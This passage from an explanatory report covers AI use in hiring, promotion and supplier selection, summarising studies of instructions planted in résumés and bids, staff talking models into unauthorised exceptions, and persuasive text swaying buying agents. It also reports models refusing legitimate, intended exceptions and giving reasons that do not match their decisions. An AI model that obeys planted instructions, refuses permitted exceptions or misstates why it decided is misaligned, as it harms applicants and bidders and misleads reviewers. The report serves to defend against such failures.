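The 65% partly reflects missing instructions. A new human assistant who hadn't been told the limits of a recruiter's authority might also do as the recruiter asked. The 1% understates the risk from a determined employee, who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. With a 6% chance per attempt, the figure would be 71%.

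The study also tested whether the models could recognise legitimate authority. The surrounding software identified the user to the model. With both controls in place, three of the four models complied with every authorised request. Requests from users who only claimed authority in their message generally failed, and GPT-OSS-120B refused all of these and all other unauthorised requests.

### Instructions inside résumés

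Roy and colleagues also planted instructions in the résumés and compared several ways of presenting the text to the models. They report in their introduction that separating résumé text from instructions reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but their detailed results show that this can't be true of every model. Without protection, three of the four models often followed the planted instructions. A warning combined with marking greatly reduced compliance by MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply even with both.

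An employer therefore has to test the model it will use, and test again when the tool vendor changes the model. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas real applicants can adapt to the safeguards they encounter.

### When the reasons don't match the decision

A manipulated decision may come with a convincing explanation. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 comparisons in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the manipulator wanted. The decision flipped in 93, and each time the justification had a new problem. In one case, the model changed its record of the requirements from unmet to met, although the résumé was the same. In another, it changed its decision but gave reasons that supported the old one.

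A reviewer can catch the second kind of error by comparing the decision with the reasons. The first kind is harder to spot because the decision and the reasons agree, so the reviewer has to check the résumé. A model can also resist a request and still give inaccurate reasons, but the paper reports this in only 8 of the 2,098 cases in which the decision stayed the same.

The researchers could see what had changed because they had the model's answer from before the attack. An employer can do the same for staff requests by first running every file without any request and keeping the results. Even if the model gives consistent reasons, that doesn't prove it made its decision for those reasons.

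### Treating submissions as evidence only

The employer should instruct the model to treat everything in an application or bid as material to judge, never as an instruction, and should mark where that material begins and ends. It should also remove anything a person reading the document couldn't see. The cheaper of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. At the rates they found, it would flag about 130 of 10,000 applications, and about 18 of those would be false alarms, such as leftovers from a template. A person should therefore review each flagged file instead of the system rejecting it automatically. General-purpose detectors did much worse. Two missed at least 93% of the résumés with hidden text, and a third flagged nearly every résumé.

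These measures work better against commands than against false facts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built a prototype that reads applications for public aid and tested it with four LLMs. Much like bids, these applications consist of a form and attachments. The first five rows below show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the system handled honest files without any errors.

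| Aim of the attack | No safeguard | Marking | Screening for commands | All safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 33% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Reveal internal decision rules | 17% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Falsify the summary | 8% | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| Mark an unmet requirement as met | 6% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| *Honest files handled correctly* | 80.5% | 59% | 80.5% | 59% |

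The differences in the rows for false summaries and unmet requirements are small enough to be due to chance. Most successful attacks on the summary put a plausible false figure in an attachment, and the model reported it instead of the correct figure from the official form. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that the safeguards failed because they look for commands and don't check where a fact came from. They call this a hypothesis because few such attacks succeeded.

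Marking also made the models much worse at reading honest files. An employer that adds it should rerun its constructed pairs, because the loss of good applicants may outweigh the gain in security. Screening did not have this effect here, but David C warns that attackers can reword a command in endless ways to get past a filter.

Instructions to the model can't protect an organisation from ordinary lies. If a bidder overstates its delivery record, the model can extract the claim accurately and still be wrong about the supplier. The organisation has to check important facts against a source the bidder doesn't control, such as a licence register or the organisation's own delivery records. These measures also don't prevent sellers from tailoring accurate descriptions to an AI buyer.

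### Checking permissions outside the model

In the tests of staff requests, ordinary software identified the user, but the model still decided whether to apply the limits on that user's authority. An organisation can take that decision away from the model by giving the HR director, but not the recruiter, an on-screen control for waiving requirements. The software can then apply any waiver after the model has finished its assessment, so persuading the model to grant an exception has no effect.

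The recruiter could still influence the assessment itself by adding comments for the model to read. The official assessment should therefore use a fixed prompt that only designated people can edit, with any comments stored separately.

Permission checks don't stop people from misusing authority they really have. Roy and colleagues point out that a system may correctly follow an administrator's request even if the request implements an inappropriate hiring practice. One test request was to reject a candidate who met every requirement.

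A model's training is an unreliable defence against attempts to steer the result. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 LLMs to choose interview questions from a bank of 200, some of which were unlawful under American federal rules. Over roughly 100,000 trials, the models generally avoided the unlawful questions when the context contained little pressure, but chose them much more often when it contained more. Telling the models to obey the law reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. An employer can instead use software that accepts only questions its lawyers have approved, whoever makes the request.

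### Why refusing every exception is also a failure

Some exceptions are lawful and intended, so a system that never makes them is not necessarily the safest. An applicant whose disability rules out a timed typing test may be entitled to show the same skill in another way. An employer may also have decided in advance that a director can waive a certificate requirement for someone with long experience. If the system refuses such an exception, the candidate loses an opportunity the employer meant to give her, and staff may start making exceptions by email, where nobody records them.

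A low rate of unauthorised compliance doesn't show whether a system also refuses legitimate requests. In the tests of staff requests, banning all changes and allowing only authorised ones both reduced that rate to 6%, but only the second left room for legitimate exceptions. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor how often the system grants unauthorised requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones.

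Models may tend to refuse exceptions anyway. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Its cases include people whose circumstances make a generally fair rule unreasonable for them. This is another reason to have a named person decide on exceptions and software carry out the decision.

### Recording exceptions separately

Suppose the retailer shortlists Amina without a payroll certificate because the HR director has waived that requirement. The record should state that she doesn't hold the certificate and, in a separate entry, who waived the requirement, when and why. If the record marks the requirement as met, a later reviewer can't tell a permitted exception from an error or a successful manipulation.

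LLMs can mistake a policy exception for compliance even when nobody is manipulating them. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that classifies policy exceptions separately from compliance and non-compliance. In 11 loan applications, it correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions. In one of the two it missed, the LLM recognised the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception.

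Separate records also let an employer check whether its exceptions are wise. Roy and colleagues cite research that links shorter employee tenure to managers making exceptions to test-based hiring recommendations. Public buyers have another reason to keep these records, because agencies in American bid protests generally have to produce a record from the time of the evaluation, according to National Law Review. Evaluators who relied heavily on AI may struggle to explain which instructions they used or whether they treated all bidders alike.

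A record of exceptions doesn't prevent bad ones, and it is useful only if someone reads it. It also won't include favours done earlier, such as a manager telling a friend which criteria the model would score.

### Requiring approval before an agent acts

A manipulated system that only scores files can produce a bad ranking. If it can also send messages, sign contracts or spend money, it can do damage before anyone looks at the ranking. Cisneros-González and colleagues rated the potential harm of successful attacks on a scale from 0 to 4. Sending a file to the wrong place, the most common successful attack, averaged 1, while inserting false payment or contact details averaged 4. An organisation should therefore set permissions according to the worst thing an agent could do with them, even if that is unlikely.

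David C passes on the rule that, while a model is processing text from an outside party, it should have no more access than that party would. An agent reading a bid should not be able to open rival bids or the payment system. It can draft a reply or prepare an order, and software can hold either one until an authorised person approves it.

In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. An organisation should therefore give an agent only the access its current task requires, and enforce those limits outside the model instead of relying on the agent to follow them.

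Approval fails if the approver sees only what the agent has prepared. Someone approving a payment should compare the account number with the supplier's existing record, not with the agent's summary of the invoice. An agent that may place orders of up to $500 without approval could spend $50,000 in a hundred orders, so it also needs a limit on total spending. Requiring approval for outgoing actions also doesn't help an applicant who was ranked too low because the ranking was manipulated.

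The organisation should also log the text the model received, its output and every action it attempted, including those the software blocked. David C notes that attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so repeated failed actions may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

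## Promotion, performance ratings and dismissal

An employer deciding on promotions, ratings and dismissals has watched its employees for months or years. Employees can therefore influence the decision through their daily work, while job applicants can influence it only through what they submit. What the employer has learned about its employees should make these decisions easier than hiring, but much of it comes from managers, who have their own reasons for rating someone high or low. Much of the rest comes from workplace data such as sales figures, delivery times and closed support tickets.

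Employees adapt their work to whatever those data measure. Suppose Amina got the payroll job, and her bonus depends on how many staff queries her team closes. She can raise the count by taking the easy queries first and not stopping to train a new colleague. A system that scores her on that count will then rate her higher even though she is doing the job worse. Promotions are also much rarer than hires, so an employer has fewer results of its own to learn from.

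### What past promotions teach a system

A developer can train a scoring model on ten years of promotions and use it to suggest whom to promote next. The model estimates which employees most resemble the people managers promoted, but that resemblance may not predict who would do the higher job well.

In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested the old claim that organisations promote people who are good at their jobs until they reach a job they are bad at. In data on almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms, they found that firms systematically promoted their best sellers, who became worse managers. Other information in the firms' records predicted managerial quality better than sales performance did. A model trained on these promotions would learn to pick the top sellers, and it would look accurate if the developer tested how well it predicted promotions.

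The firms may still have had a good reason to promote their best salespeople, since the hope of promotion can motivate a whole sales team. Benson and colleagues leave open whether that benefit outweighs the harm from having weaker managers. An employer that starts promoting people for their managerial potential may therefore need another way to reward its best salespeople.

*“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a North American retail chain. Supervisors rated each employee from 1 to 3 on past performance and from 1 to 3 on potential, a forecast of what the person could contribute. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating and 13% less likely to be promoted. The difference in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap.

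The forecasts were consistently too low for women. Women later outperformed men who had received the same two ratings and were less likely to leave the firm, yet managers rated their potential lower again the following year. Managers may have used high potential ratings to keep men they feared losing. Managers also gave the later performance ratings, but women had better sales figures too in the part of the firm where these were available.

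A model trained on this chain's promotions would weight potential ratings heavily, because an extra point for potential raised the chance of promotion more than an extra point for performance did. Deleting employees' sex from the data would leave the lower ratings in place.

Even the plain facts in a personnel file can reflect earlier favouritism. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that the choice of project leaders was crucial in explaining why women won fewer promotions early in their careers. An entry such as "led four projects" in a man's file may be accurate, but it also reflects a manager's decision to give him those projects.

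An employer can instead train the model on how people performed after promotion. This raises the selective labels problem again, because the employer has outcomes only for the people it promoted, and there are far fewer cases than in hiring.

### How LLMs rate people's work

LLMs get their best results when rating written work. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with human raters on 744 pieces of work, using the consensus of outside experts as the standard. The best models' ratings correlated 0.62 with that consensus, compared with 0.50 for the human raters' combined ratings. Newer models also showed little halo effect, in which one good impression raises every other rating, but the older GPT-4 was more prone to it. These results support using an LLM to grade written reports, but much of what an employee does in a year is never written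 down.

LLMs do worse without a clear standard. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. They told it to put the worst 20% in the bottom category, and it put 0.2% there. When it rated the executives five at a time, the figure rose only to 0.8%. Human managers are lenient in much the same way. The test was harsh because the model had only each executive's name and company.

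The model did better on job applications that another copy of it had invented at five levels of quality. When it rated five applications at once and was told that each category should hold a fifth of them, its ratings came close to that distribution. Rating the applications together also made the ratings more accurate. Telling the model how to spread its ratings did little to improve accuracy, so an employer shouldn't take a wide spread as a sign that the ratings are right.

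The third test had objective data. Online workers typed out text from 100 images on ten pages, and raters had to estimate each worker's overall percentage from the result of one page. Workers averaged 42.5%. Someone who got 3 out of 10 on a page was probably a little unlucky, so the best estimate is somewhere between 30% and the average. The LLM's ratings almost exactly followed this formula:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

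The LLM gave the worker with a result of 3 out of 10 a rating of about 36. Human raters averaged nearly the same, about 35.5, when nothing depended on the rating. When they knew the rating set the worker's bonus, they added almost 10 points, which raised this below-average worker to about 45. The LLM's ratings didn't change. Individual human raters also disagreed widely about workers with the same result.

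The LLM's advantages were therefore that it was consistent and that the bonus did not affect its ratings. A spreadsheet with the same formula would have both advantages, so an employer with good numerical data may not need an LLM to combine them. An employer that lacks such data and asks an LLM to rate "overall contribution" from 1 to 5 should expect most ratings to be in the middle or higher.

### When employees describe their own work

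Many reviews start from an employee's own account of the year, which may favor confident writers. The closest evidence is about scientific papers rather than employees. *A Hierarchical Framework for Measuring Scientific Paper Innovation via Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which an LLM replaced self-praise such as "significantly better" with neutral wording. Innovation scores fell notably when the scoring model read only the abstract and introduction, but changed less when it read all the sections. An employer can likewise reduce the effect of boasting by giving the model the employee's work as well as the description of it.

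Agreement with managers' ratings does not rule out this kind of bias. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers' scores for 504 conference papers more closely than the reviewers matched each other (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper warns that a model can agree this well and still favour certain styles of writing, which the human reviewers may also favour.

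Modest employees are already at a disadvantage with human readers. *Gender Differences in Self-Promotion and Career Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which women promoted themselves less than men and, as a result, were 12 percentage points less likely to be advised to try the more ambitious task. The gap remained when advisers could see how the workers had performed. AI writing tools may not close this gap. In *The Effects of AI Assistance on Self-Promotion*, Koch, Kragl and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence that AI help lowers people's numerical ratings of themselves, with no significant difference between men and women.

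An employer can run a paired test on its own system. Someone takes 50 old self-assessments and writes a modest and a boastful version of each, using the same facts. The employer then compares the scores the system gives the two versions.

### What companies do with reviews and monitoring data

The best-documented company practice is using LLMs to draft reviews. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) says that Citi has a tool that drafts evaluations from data across the bank, JPMorgan's LLM Suite helps with year-end reviews, and Boston Consulting Group's assistant reportedly cuts writing time by 40%. Disney encourages employees to prepare their own reviews with AI, according to a Business Insider report cited in The Business Times' *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review*. In a survey by the company Headway, described in TechRadar's *Your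 boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%.

None of these accounts shows that a model chooses whom to promote. Text drafted by AI still affects the decision, because a promotion committee reads it. Dellarocas argues that AI makes weak evidence sound as convincing as strong evidence. He proposes that AI search for specific examples of an employee's work, such as a memo correcting a flawed assumption, and link each one to its source, while people make all the ratings. His article does not test whether this leads to better promotion decisions.

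UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* cites a 2021 Bloomberg report that Amazon delivery drivers received automated dismissal emails with no human manager involved. The system tracked their speed, idle time, seatbelt use and customer interactions. The article also cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that IBM used its Watson system's forecasts of employees' future performance when deciding pay rises.

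Accurate monitoring data can still mislead. A van's location record may show that it stood still for 20 minutes, but the driver may have been waiting at a closed road or helping a customer who had fallen. One bad week is also a small sample. Before using a measure, an employer should find out what else could produce a low figure and let employees explain theirs. Dellarocas would also exclude private messages and casual conversations.

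Employees' use of AI also makes output harder to interpret. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by the software company monday.com, in which managers in Singapore struggled to tell how much of an employee's work AI had done. If Amina's team produces twice as many reports as last year, the number alone no longer shows that the team worked harder or better.

### Forty promotions a year

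Suppose a firm promotes 40 people a year, and 70% of those its managers choose turn out well. A vendor claims that its system would raise this to 80%. The firm lets the system choose half the promotions and its managers the other half. The number it needs in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For 70% and 80%, n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290.

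| Managers' success rate | System's success rate | Promotions needed in each group | Years at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 | 62 |
| 70% | 80% | 290 | 14.5 |
| 70% | 90% | 59 | 3 |

After one year, the firm might find that 14 of the managers' 20 choices and 16 of the system's 20 had done well. The system's lead of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the system could be anywhere from 17 points worse than the managers to 37 points better. If the firm waited the full 14 years, the vendor would have replaced the model many times.

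Researchers get around this by combining data from many firms. Sales Growth Company's *The Peter Principle in Sales* (2026) reports 1,553 promotions in the study of sales workers, or only about a dozen for each of the 131 firms. A vendor could combine its clients' results in the same way if the clients' jobs were similar enough.

There is little evidence that AI improves promotion decisions. The LLM studies described above covered ratings of chief executives, job applications, typing and written work, and none followed people promoted on an LLM's advice. The older research on formulas doesn't make up for this, because it is weaker for promotion than for hiring.

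### Uses that the employer can check now

Some uses of AI don't require the firm to wait for outcomes, because a person can check each result when it appears.

| Use | What the employer can check | What a mistake usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling evidence | Whether each source exists and supports the claim | A few minutes, if someone opens the source |
| Comparing managers' ratings | Whether a second reader of the same work agrees that a rating is out of line | An unnecessary discussion |
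| Finding overlooked candidates | Whether the person meets the requirements and wants the job | One more file to read |
| Ranking finalists | How the winner did, years later, but not how the others would have done | A weak manager, and a lost promotion for someone better |
| Deciding dismissals | Very little, because the person has gone | Someone's livelihood |

Suppose one store manager gives 60% of her staff the top rating and another gives it to 15%. The first may be more generous or may have a better team. An LLM can grade a sample of written work from both teams against the same criteria, and a senior manager can then look into any mismatch. When the system is used to find overlooked candidates for promotion, it should add names to the managers' list but never remove any. At the retail chain, the obvious people to add would have been women with top performance ratings and low potential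 ratings.

Both uses still carry risks. A search for evidence can miss work that left no documents, such as calming an angry client by phone. A manager who receives a neat file may not look further.

Dismissal is harder to automate than a system's error rates suggest, because most employees do their jobs adequately. Suppose 40 of a retailer's 2,000 employees are failing, and a system correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 36 employees who are failing and 98 who aren't, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A flag might justify a conversation with the employee, but it is far too weak to justify dismissal. Some laws also forbid employers to fully automate dismissals.

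### The case for giving managers less say

A supporter of automation could reply that the firm with 40 promotions a year can't validate its managers either. It trusts them out of habit, and their favouritism goes largely unchecked. Some managers also underrate their best people to avoid losing them. Research cited by Benson and colleagues links this practice, called talent hoarding, to lower promotion rates for women.

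Managers can also defeat a system designed to curb lenient ratings by choosing not to use it. UNSW BusinessThink describes an experiment in which Lin, Cheng and Humphreys gave 242 experienced managers an algorithm's rating of a hypothetical employee. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only 42% did when it recommended a low one. Managers who worried about damaging their relationship with the employee were more reluctant to use the low rating. Letting managers adjust the final score made no difference, but when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used it despite the low rating. An employer that makes such a tool optional may therefore end up with the same lenient ratings and a false impression that they are objective.

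This is a good reason to check managers more closely, but it doesn't show that an AI system would choose better. If an LLM reads managers' ratings and comments, its input reflects their favouritism as well as the evidence. A single system also applies any bias it has to every employee, whereas the biases of 40 managers may partly offset one another.

Removing the biased evidence can also make promotion decisions worse. Benson and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the retail chain had ignored potential ratings and employees' sex. The promotion gap would nearly have disappeared, but the people promoted would have performed less well on average, because the potential ratings, though biased, helped predict performance. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would have closed the gap and improved predicted performance. However, the economists note that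 managers might respond by giving women lower ratings. A rule that treats men and women differently also raises legal questions.

The chain could make these calculations because it had tens of thousands of employees to study. An employer of that size could reasonably test a formula for ranking candidates, provided it has a measure of success that doesn't come from the same managers. A firm with 40 promotions a year can instead use its system to flag strong performers whom managers leave off the promotion list. The manager then has to give a reason that someone else can check.

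## Selecting suppliers and negotiating with them

An organisation that buys something usually finds possible suppliers, checks which ones are eligible, scores their bids, negotiates and awards the contract. AI systems can help with every step, but suppliers can use AI too. A company that bids for hundreds of contracts a year can study how buyers' software evaluates bids and adapt its own, which few job applicants could do.

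Suppose a city wants to buy a new payroll system.

| Step | What an AI system can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers | Search the web and trade directories | It misses good suppliers on websites it tends to avoid |
| Checking eligibility | Look up licences, tax status and past contracts | It confuses two companies with similar names |
| Scoring bids | Grade each bid against the published criteria | The order, a famous name or polished wording changes the grades |
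| Negotiating | Exchange offers on price and quantity | It accepts a loss, or does badly against some suppliers' agents |
| Awarding | Draft the decision and the reasons for it | The reasons don't explain the choice |

### Finding suppliers

AI agents can already search for suppliers. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The instructions in *Project Vend*, quoted by Willison, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Anthropic reports that Claude searched the web effectively for unusual items. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

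The shop still lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked the agent into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a large loss. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and more complex software, and opened shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although the agents still had serious flaws when working on their own. Because several things changed at once, the profit doesn't show that the agent got better at choosing suppliers. Finding two sellers also doesn't show that either offered the best price.

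An agent can find good suppliers and still choose badly among them. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let them search the web. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

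These preferences could outweigh the quality of the item. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. Agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better one came from an avoided website. They chose it 19% of the time when both websites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse item came from the avoided website.

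Agents chose the same items more often when Song and colleagues put a preferred website's name on them. A familiar website may be a reasonable clue about things a listing leaves out, such as refunds. Supplying the missing information reduced the preference, so the city should have its agent collect the same facts about every supplier before comparing them.

A second model would probably help little. Models had opposite preferences on only 2 of the 12 most common websites, so two models would often share the same preference. The city could instead list 20 suitable suppliers from a trade directory and count how many the agent finds.

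### Checking eligibility

Most eligibility checks follow fixed rules, so ordinary software can apply them once it has the right records. Albania's government plans to have Diella, an AI system it has given the title of minister, open a virtual file on each business. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the file would draw on more than 40 public registers, and companies would no longer have to collect documents for each bid.

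A shared register would save bidders a lot of work, but a wrong entry could exclude a company from every tender at once. Bidders therefore need to see their own files and have errors corrected before the deadline. The software should also match companies by registration number, since many have similar names.

### What sways a buying agent

Most studies of AI buyers have used consumer goods. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings, number of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored", creating 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product. They asked the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person.

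Their estimates can be used to calculate how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. An agent that ignored position would choose each position 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first: 37% | Bottom row, third: 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second: 27% | Bottom row, first: 3% |
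| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third: 20% | Bottom row, second: 6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce its effect, which persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page. The models also chose different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. These models are now old, but the differences between versions still suggest that a supplier could lose sales just because its customers' software was updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from choosing products in the bottom row more often to choosing those in the top row more often.

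Sellers can also exploit a buying agent's preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent study competitors' sales and then rewrite a product's description, without changing the product itself. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent.

People respond to some of the same cues as AI models. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between pairs of products, some of which carried a line such as "This product is a best seller!" These lines shifted people's choices by about 10 percentage points, and product order shifted them by 4. The largest shifts among the models, across price, ratings, order and these lines, exceeded 90 points. Not all of these shifts are bias, because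 a buyer usually wants an agent to strongly favor the cheaper of two products that are otherwise alike.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, studied agents that must find the best option in a large pool. The researchers made one option slightly better than the rest, then added persuasive text to a weaker one, such as a claim of 10,000 sales in the past month. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 frequently chose the weaker option, even though they could identify the best one.

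Some of that text was false evidence, though, and a model that believed it was more deceived than biased. In the recruitment test, for example, where academic background was one of the criteria, the researchers gave some weaker candidates a fake MIT degree. A human reader with no way to check might have believed it too. This is another reason for the city to check bidders' claims against outside sources, as well as guarding against planted instructions.

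### From shopping to contracts

A city buying a payroll system publishes detailed requirements, whereas Allouah and colleagues' agents mostly had none. When the researchers did specify a budget, colour or brand, the newest models made almost no mistakes. This suggests that clear requirements would make an agent's choices less arbitrary. They may not be enough, because the agents in Song and colleagues' study still favoured certain websites even though the requests had specific requirements.

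Contract bids also differ from shopping listings because they may run to hundreds of pages, and the buyer may question the bidder about them. There are usually only a few bidders, so a grid of eight products is a poor model of how an evaluator sees them. But a company bidding for a $5 million contract has far more reason to tailor its wording than someone selling staplers. The shopping studies are therefore useful for identifying effects to test for, but a poor guide to their size.

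The city can run paired tests on old bids, changing only the order of the bids, the bidders' names or the writing style to see whether the evaluation changes. Its human evaluators should take the same tests, since they may also favour a famous company or the current supplier.

### Why a two-point lead may mean nothing

Suppose quality counts for 60% of the city's total score and price for 40%. Bidder A gets a total of 82 and Bidder B gets 80. A formula sets the price score, so that score is the same in every run. An LLM scores quality, and its score for the same bid varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points.

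Since quality counts for 60%, each bidder's total varies by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. The difference between the two totals varies by more, because both scores can move:

√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 points

Even if the two bids were equally good, one would lead by at least 2 points in about 56% of runs, so Bidder A's lead in a single run doesn't show that its bid is better.

The city can reduce this noise by scoring each bid several times and averaging the results. Suppose that A really is better by 2 points. The third column below shows how often B would come first anyway. The last column shows how often B would come first if the model also gave B 5 extra points for quality in every run because it has a famous name. (The figures assume that runs are independent and the scores follow a bell curve.)

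| Runs averaged | Typical variation in the difference | B wins, no preference | B wins, preference for its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 28% | 62% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 12% | 72% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2% | 85% |
| 25 | 0.7 | Under 1% | 93% |

Averaging 12 runs makes a wrong result unlikely if the AI system has no preference for either supplier. If a preference gives B 5 extra quality points, B's total rises by 3 points, which turns its 2-point deficit into a 1-point lead. Averaging then makes the wrong result more likely because it makes this false lead more stable. Paired tests with swapped supplier names can reveal such a preference.

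The city should also fix the number of runs before opening the bids. Otherwise, an official could rerun the scoring until a favourite came first. If two bids are equally good, each has about a 97% chance of leading in at least one of five runs. The city also needs a rule, published in advance, for leads too small to trust, such as having people compare the two bids again or choosing the cheaper one.

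### When two agents bargain

Walmart already uses Pactum's AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They tested how well LLMs bargain by running 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

In the basic version, a seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

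Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the outcome if both sides reason perfectly from what they know and what they can infer from each other's offers. The table shows how much of the largest possible surplus (the two sides' combined profit from a deal) the agents achieved when the same model played both sides.

| Agents | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Deals in which one side accepted a loss |
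|---|---|---|---|
| Older, weaker models | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Middle models | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Best models | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | None |

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark. If each round of delay reduced the value of the deal as the prompts specified, the agents would keep only 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% for the benchmark. Liang and Xu treat this calculation as a stress test, since two agents can exchange offers in seconds. The delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer.

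The loss-making deals are a more practical problem, but ordinary software can prevent them. If an agent in this experiment agreed to sell 60 units for 1,700, a simple check would show that they cost 1,800 to make. Buyers should also want suppliers to have such a check, because a supplier that loses money on a contract may reduce quality or fail to deliver.

Models from different companies also divided the surplus differently. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's figure could mean that its models bargain hard as buyers or concede too much as sellers. When the three companies' best models negotiated with each other, Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, which suggests that it concedes too much in that role. Google's Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

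A buyer's result therefore depends partly on which model the supplier uses. Suppose a deal creates $100,000 of surplus. A buyer using Gemini could expect about $50,000 if the seller also used Google's models, but an average of $67,000 against the best models from the other two companies. If a supplier changed its model, the buyer's share could change even if the product and its costs stayed the same. An organisation that tests its agent only against a copy of itself won't detect this effect, so it should test against several different models.

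More capable models don't always negotiate better. Qwen's best model created nearly all the possible surplus but was the weakest seller against other companies' models. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one did better, though it had only a small advantage as a buyer. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

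Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. The prompts told both agents how costly delay was for each side, and those costs explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Real suppliers won't usually know how urgently the buyer wants a deal, so the effect may be smaller in practice. The form of the negotiation also affected the results, with GPT-5-mini's buyer share rising from 41.9% to 51.3% when the agents could exchange only numbers.

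The experiment covered one kind of product in an invented market and deliberately left out the approvals and price checks that companies normally use. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Liang and Xu expect results for particular models to change with updates. Before letting an agent negotiate, a buyer should repeat the test with its own type of contract and store its maximum price in separate software that blocks any deal above it.

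### Conflicts of interest and collusion

A bidder may have a financial interest in the system that judges its bid. For example, Diella, Albania's AI "minister", uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). If Albania used Diella to compare bids for office software, Microsoft's technology might help judge a bid from Microsoft.

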